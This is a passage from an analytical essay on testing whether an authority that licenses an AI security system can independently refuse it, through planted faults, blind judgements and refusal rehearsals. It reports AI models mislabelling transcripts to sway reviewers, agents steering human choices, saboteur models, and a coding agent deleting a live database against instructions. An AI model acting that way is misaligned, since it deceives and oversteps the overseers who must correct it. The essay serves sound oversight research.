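The most direct remedy is to maintain a *fallback*. In the earlier worked example, officials would lose 400 by refusing, so they renew whatever the test shows, and the expected loss is 50 (a 5% chance of 1,000 units of harm). Suppose a fallback removes the loss due to dependence, so that officials would lose only 50 by refusing. They would then refuse after a bad result, which happens in 11.6% of reviews, for an average loss of 5.8 per review. The test misses a fifth of unsafe systems, which adds an expected loss of 10. The total expected loss falls from 50 to about 16, so the fallback is worth maintaining if it costs less than about 34 per review.

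That calculation assumes that the fallback works, so the authority would need to test it regularly. A reviewer also cannot provide some kinds of fallback. The Justice Department, for example, could not keep a spare audit firm ready in case it wanted to indict one of the Big Four.

A *partial or staged refusal* needs less preparation. The surveillance court's 2009 limits on searches of phone records were easier to accept than an end to the programme. FirstEnergy's early closure was also a partial refusal, but its conditions were weak. The company promised an extra operator in the control room, and the NRC misunderstood what the operator would do. Some NRC managers doubted whether the earlier closing date and cooler reactor made much difference.

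Delay also leaves people exposed to whatever prompted the refusal. The Defense Department called Anthropic a security risk and required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. That makes sense if the risk is small or grows slowly, but if a model might sabotage the network it runs on, officials would need to cut its access first and accept some disruption.

Approvals can also *lapse by default*, as Section 702 did, so that supporters have to make their case again. But a hard deadline creates an emergency. In June 2026, officials warned of attacks on the World Cup and the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), a critical commentary, called these warnings scaremongering. Lawmakers with a week to decide may renew a programme because they have no time to arrange an alternative.

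The yearly court approval made the deadline less abrupt by leaving months between the lapse and the end of surveillance. An AI licence could work similarly. Officials would have to decide on renewal six months before the system has to stop, and if they had not renewed the licence by then, the move to the fallback would have to begin. The gap must be long enough to make the switch, but if officials can keep extending it, the expiry date will have little effect.

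The last remedy is to *limit reliance before approval*. In 1960, a company applied for US approval of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. The company pressed her hard to approve it, but very few American patients depended on the drug, so her delay did the public little harm. In 1961, doctors discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

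Early limits have a drawback, because people go without a useful product while reviewers study it, and most products are not as harmful as thalidomide. An authority could reduce this loss by letting the AI system work alongside its staff from the start, while forbidding managers to dismiss the security team or close the old log-reading service until the system had passed two or three annual reviews. The authority would pay for both during those years, but officials could refuse the first renewal without leaving the network undefended.

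## How to test a particular reviewer

An authority that already relies on an AI system can no longer limit that reliance before first approving the system. But the authority, or anyone deciding how much to trust its approval, can still find out how independent it is. A seven-step test would give a fairly good answer. It combines methods from software security, airports, medical laboratories and auditing with questions from the four views of independence. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

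Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for AI language models. They found that writers often call for human oversight without stating who should review what, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule. They also found no shared measures of how well oversight works. Any pass mark for a reviewer is therefore a judgement, and the tester should set it before seeing the results.

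In the renewal case, suppose the national audit office runs the test a year before the licence expires. Parliament funds the authority, and its head serves a fixed term. These details and all the authority's results are invented.

### Step 1: List each dependence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a way of auditing AI agents that includes a map of who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party. The audit office could make a similar map for the authority and note how long it would take to replace each supplier.

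| What the authority needs | Supplier | Who can withdraw it | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protection | The AI system | The company | 15 months |
| Log summaries | The AI system | The company | Four months, to hire analysts |
| Explanations of odd results | The company's engineers | The company | No full replacement |
| Storage for the original logs | A cloud firm that the company pays | The company | Three weeks |
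| Money | Parliament | Parliament | One budget year |
| Political support | Ministers who like the system | Those ministers | Unknown |

The times should come from suppliers' quotations or past projects, because officials who have never tried to replace something tend to guess. If nobody knows, the audit office should assume that there is no replacement. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply a similar rule, "unknown is not independent", when a developer won't disclose which AI model a tool uses. The authority has the same problem if it buys a rival security product that runs on the company's model.

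Making the list may also reveal a simple improvement. The authority could move the original logs to its own storage within three weeks, so that the company could no longer cut off the evidence by cancelling a cloud contract.

### Step 2: Ask what the reviewer would lose the next day

Suppose the authority announces that the system failed to report three intrusions. The audit office should ask what the authority would have lost by the following evening, and ask the same about a refusal to renew. The authority might lose the engineers' help after a critical report, and after a refusal it would eventually lose its network protection as well.

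Some losses follow from the contract, and anyone can look those up. Others are informal, such as engineers becoming too busy to answer questions or an official losing the chance of a job at the company. Outside researchers face harsher consequences, since those who probe AI models may lose access or receive legal threats, as Adan and colleagues note.

The audit office could ask the company to promise in writing to keep supplying logs and explanations for a year after any adverse finding. A company that already planned to do so would lose little by signing. If the company refused, the officials would know before starting that their access might depend on what they found.

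### Step 3: Plant known faults

The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often they notice them. American clinical laboratories must test samples whose contents the examiners know but the laboratory does not. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know about the objective to investigate the model.

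Companies have begun to test their automated monitors this way too. But in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which has tested monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI.

To test the authority, the audit office could copy some of last year's logs and divide them into 40 extracts. It would plant a serious fault in 20 of them and leave the other 20 unchanged. One fault might be an intruder's login that the system recorded as routine, and another might be a change that the system made to its own permissions. The officials would review the extracts with their own staff and tools but without the system.

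Some of the planted faults should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best reviewer found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were omissions, where someone had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The audit office could likewise delete an hour of one server's activity from the records.

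The untouched extracts test for false alarms, which Litvak's study did not measure. An official who called every extract suspicious would find all 20 faults without showing any ability to tell faulty extracts from untouched ones.

The audit office should also hide some faults in a full month of logs, to test how officials choose what to read. If officials catch 90% of the faults in the logs they read, but read only 5% of the logs, they catch 4.5% overall. The share that people read can be far smaller at an AI company. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected.

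The officials may have particular trouble with mistakes that the system itself tends to make, especially if they learned the job by reading its summaries. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests a way to measure this:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the system's own faults / miss rate on faults planted independently.

A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer spots the system's mistakes as well as it spots anyone else's. If the officials miss 30% of the system's known mistakes but only 10% of the audit office's, the ratio is 3, and they probably share some of the system's blind spots.

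A perfect score on 20 faults proves less than it seems to. If officials miss a proportion *m* of all such faults, the chance that they catch 20 out of 20 is

(1 − *m*)^20.

The chance of a perfect score falls to 5% when the true miss rate *m* is about 14%, so a perfect score rules out only miss rates above that, at 95% confidence. The officials would have to catch 59 out of 59 to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 out of 299 to lower it to 1%.

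Published tests of AI auditing are often smaller than this. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI auditing agent examine five models. The auditors identified all three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This result is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 63%, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent working alone uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to 61%.

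These calculations depend on the planted faults being typical of real ones. Nobody can be sure they are, because the real faults that matter most are still undiscovered.

Suppose the officials find 17 of the 20 faults and raise four false alarms. Their true miss rate could be as high as 34%.

### Step 4: Record a judgement before the explanation

An official who reads the system's explanation first may look only for evidence that fits it. Ghanem therefore wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation. Ghanem cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they had to decide first.

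The explanation may also be slanted. In simulations run by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading AI models sometimes mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. People can be easy to influence. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly told AI agents which option to favour. The people working with those agents chose that option 86% of the time, though some may have preferred it anyway.

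The officials should write down their conclusion about each extract, how confident they are, and what they would expect to find if they were wrong. The last item matters because people often check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent. They missed defects but felt confident because they ran generic checks that gave the same result for good and bad work.

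The audit office would then lock these records, show the officials the system's explanation of each extract, and let them change their minds. Some changes will be improvements, since the system may point to evidence that they overlooked. The audit office knows which extracts contain faults, so it can count how many changes were right and how many were wrong. Suppose the officials drop two of their four false alarms but also withdraw six of the 17 faults they had found, leaving them with 11 out of 20. The officials must have found each of those six explanations reasonable, and in an ordinary review nobody would have known that they had been right the first time.

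Ghanem presents the effect of the order as a hypothesis that still needs a direct test. The audit office could test it by showing half of the officials the explanations first.

### Step 5: Withdraw a service for a trial period

The audit office could next stop the log summaries for two weeks during the annual review and measure how much of the planned work the officials finish. A day would be too short, because they could wait for the summaries to return. If they finish 30% of the work, they can evidently do the review without the system, but not with their present staff.

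Network protection needs more care. The authority could move one small office to a substitute while the system stays ready to take over again. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important consideration in deciding what an AI system may do unsupervised, and it matters as much here. In a 2025 trial, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, but a backup preserved the data. The authority should prove that it can restore the system's protection before it removes any.

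Other kinds of dependence are easier to suspend. An evaluator who normally works at a developer's offices could work elsewhere for a month, and one who uses free credits could pay for access for a month.

The result depends partly on when the officials last did the work by hand. Unused skills fade, so Ghanem wants people to regularly practise unaided and be tested on how many planted faults they catch alone. If the officials practise only in the week before the trial, they will look better prepared than they would be in a real emergency.

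### Step 6: Read the record

If 10% of submissions deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer has a 90% chance of approving any given submission. The chance of thirty approvals in a row is then 0.9^30, or about 4%, so a run that long is a good reason to look more closely.

A run without refusals doesn't prove that a reviewer is weak. A reviewer who catches only half of the bad submissions would produce the same run 21% of the time, but if only 2% of submissions deserve refusal, even a perfect reviewer would produce it 55% of the time. The company may also withdraw weak submissions when it expects a refusal, so a strict reviewer might seldom have to refuse anything. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly note that when people approve most of an AI system's output unchanged, the output may be very good or the review may be a formality.

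Annual renewals are too rare for this calculation to help much. A perfect reviewer would approve ten in a row 35% of the time, and thirty renewals would take thirty years. The audit office should therefore also look at smaller decisions, such as software updates and requests for wider permissions. These decisions matter in themselves because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, the system an inspector examines may not be the one running a week later.

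To estimate how many submissions deserved refusal, the audit office needs to know what happened after each approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record how serious each defect was and whether people found it during review, after review or only once the work was in use. Suppose the authority approved all 30 updates the company submitted over three years, and three of them later caused serious faults. The auditors should read the files for those three as they stood on the day of approval. The officials should have refused any update whose file already showed warning signs, but a fault that showed no signs until later is not evidence against them.

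### Step 7: Rehearse a refusal

In the rehearsal, the audit office gives the officials realistic evidence that the system is unsafe and asks them to refuse renewal. They draft the decision, get it signed and inform the affected offices. They then move some of those offices to the fallback for a weekend before switching them back. The audit office times every stage.

The longest delay in halting a system may come after the problem has been detected. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours. At the authority, the technical switch might take an afternoon and the signature nine days, because nobody knows whether the head can refuse without consulting a minister. Ghanem recommends comparing the time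 a halt takes with the time in which the harm would occur. Nine days might be acceptable if quality were declining slowly, but would be too long if the system were letting intruders in.

Suppose the weekend goes well, but the fallback can protect only three of the authority's twelve offices. Extending it to the other nine would take 15 months, but the licence expires in 12.

A rehearsal can show whether the officials have the power to refuse and somewhere to go afterwards, but it can't reproduce the fear of a real refusal, when a minister is angry and hospitals are calling.

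### Combining the results

The results should not be averaged, because excellent legal protection does not make up for being unable to find faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on three things: who controls the auditor, whether it shares technology with the system it audits, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the overall grade. They compared this rule with averaging in a mathematical model covering all 64 combinations of grades. The average overstated the protection against a determined opponent in 92% of the combinations, and the lowest grade did so in 27%. These figures follow from values they assumed, not from measurements of real audits.

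A single overall grade would still hide what needs fixing. It is more useful to sort the failures by what should happen next.

| Consequence | Results that should lead to it |
|---|---|
| The authorisation no longer counts as an independent approval | The officials could not refuse whatever the evidence showed; the company could block the finding or alter the only evidence unnoticed; the officials' unaided miss rate is above a limit fixed in advance |
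| A second reviewer must examine the same evidence | The officials abandon correct judgements after reading the system's explanations; they cannot finish the review without the system; the record contains refusals that they should have made |
| The reviewer discloses the problem | The reviewer has shown that it can replace the supplier before the next decision; a tie affects someone with no part in the decision |

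A failure in the top row does not necessarily make the licence legally invalid, but the authority should stop presenting the renewal as evidence that the system is safe. The items in the bottom row resemble the conflicts that evaluators already disclose under AEF-1.

A second reviewer helps only if it does not share the first one's weakness. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an outside firm that used the same AI model as the system under audit caught and reported 9% of missed faults in the worst case. An internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records caught and reported 52%. These percentages also rest on assumed values, but they are a reason to ask what software an outside firm uses before hiring it. The authority's second reviewer should work from the original logs and never see the system's summaries.

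The authority fails in the top row. Even with strong evidence of danger, the officials could not refuse in time without leaving nine offices undefended, so their threshold for refusing is probably too high for any likely test result to meet. They should renew only until they can finish the fallback, three months past the current expiry date, and tell the public that they are renewing because they can't yet stop. If they keep the full annual licence, they will have no natural point to reconsider.

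They also need a second reviewer, because the system's explanations led them to abandon six correct judgements. Until they move the logs, they should disclose that the company pays to store them. When the fallback covers all twelve offices, the audit office can repeat the rehearsal. If the rehearsal succeeds and the officials' miss rate is within the limit, outsiders can start to treat the next renewal as a real decision.

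### When structure and substance disagree

A lawyer who read only the authority's statute would probably call the authority independent, because its head serves a fixed term, parliament funds it, and nobody at the company can dismiss its officials. The audit office would say it is not independent, because those officials cannot finish their review without the system and have no safe way to refuse. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the extreme example of a regulator-appointed auditor that uses the audited system's own model and relies on that system's self-reported logs. The auditor gets the highest mark for who controls it but an overall grade of zero.

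Officials can also appear excellent in tests when the statute protects their independence very poorly. For example, a minister might be able to dismiss the authority's head at any time, but the officials might have caught 58 of 59 planted faults, kept their judgements when the system gave a different answer, and refused two updates that year.

Each reading has some merit, because the test results show what the officials can do now and the statute shows what might stop them next year. A serious failure to find faults or to refuse should decide the matter, whatever the statute provides. Good results under a weak statute deserve some credit, but the authority should be tested again whenever the minister, the head or the contract changes. The Grand Chamber similarly looks harder at what investigators did when their formal position raises doubts.

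### Gaming the test

Reviewers who know a test is coming will try harder. Pistillo and colleagues warn that, for this reason, tests with planted faults probably overstate how well reviewers detect faults in practice. Effort can change the result greatly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine. The audit office should therefore give the officials the same hours, staff and tools as in an ordinary review, and plant some faults in ordinary work without announcing a test.

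Officials could also learn what planted faults usually look like. Ghanem recommends keeping the test material secret and changing it regularly. The system that guards the authority's network could read an emailed list of the faults, so the audit office should keep the list on paper or on a computer that never connects to that network.

The record of approvals is easy to manipulate too. An authority that wanted to look strict could refuse a few trivial updates each year and approve everything important. Reading the refusals instead of just counting them should expose this.

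### The risk of running it

Trials can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. A planted intrusion might set off a real emergency response, and an office using an untested substitute might suffer a real attack. Planting faults in copies, moving one office at a time and naming a person who can stop the trial would remove much of this danger. Where no safe trial is possible, the audit office should record the dependence as untested and assume the worst. If an authority never practices working without the system, a long outage at the company would force it to do so in every office at once.

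The full test would also be expensive for an evaluator with 30 staff. A small organisation could start by listing dependences, asking about the next day's losses and reading past decisions, which need only documents and interviews. It could then plant faults in the work that matters most.

### Who tests the testers

The audit office might have the same weaknesses as the authority. For example, it could easily use the same company's security software. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grading to auditors as well as to the systems they audit. The audit office should at least publish its own list of dependencies.

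This need not lead to an endless chain of testers, because the audit office has a narrower job than the authority. The authority has to judge whether a complicated system is safe when nobody knows the right answer in advance, while the audit office already knows where it put the faults. It could leave a sealed list of them with a court before the test, then publish the list and the officials' answers so that anyone could check the score.

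Even with a sealed list, the audit office would not know whether the faults were too easy. It could find out by giving the same extracts to analysts at another agency who have never used the system. If they also caught nearly all the faults, the authority's good score would be little evidence of its skill, and the audit office would need to plant harder ones.
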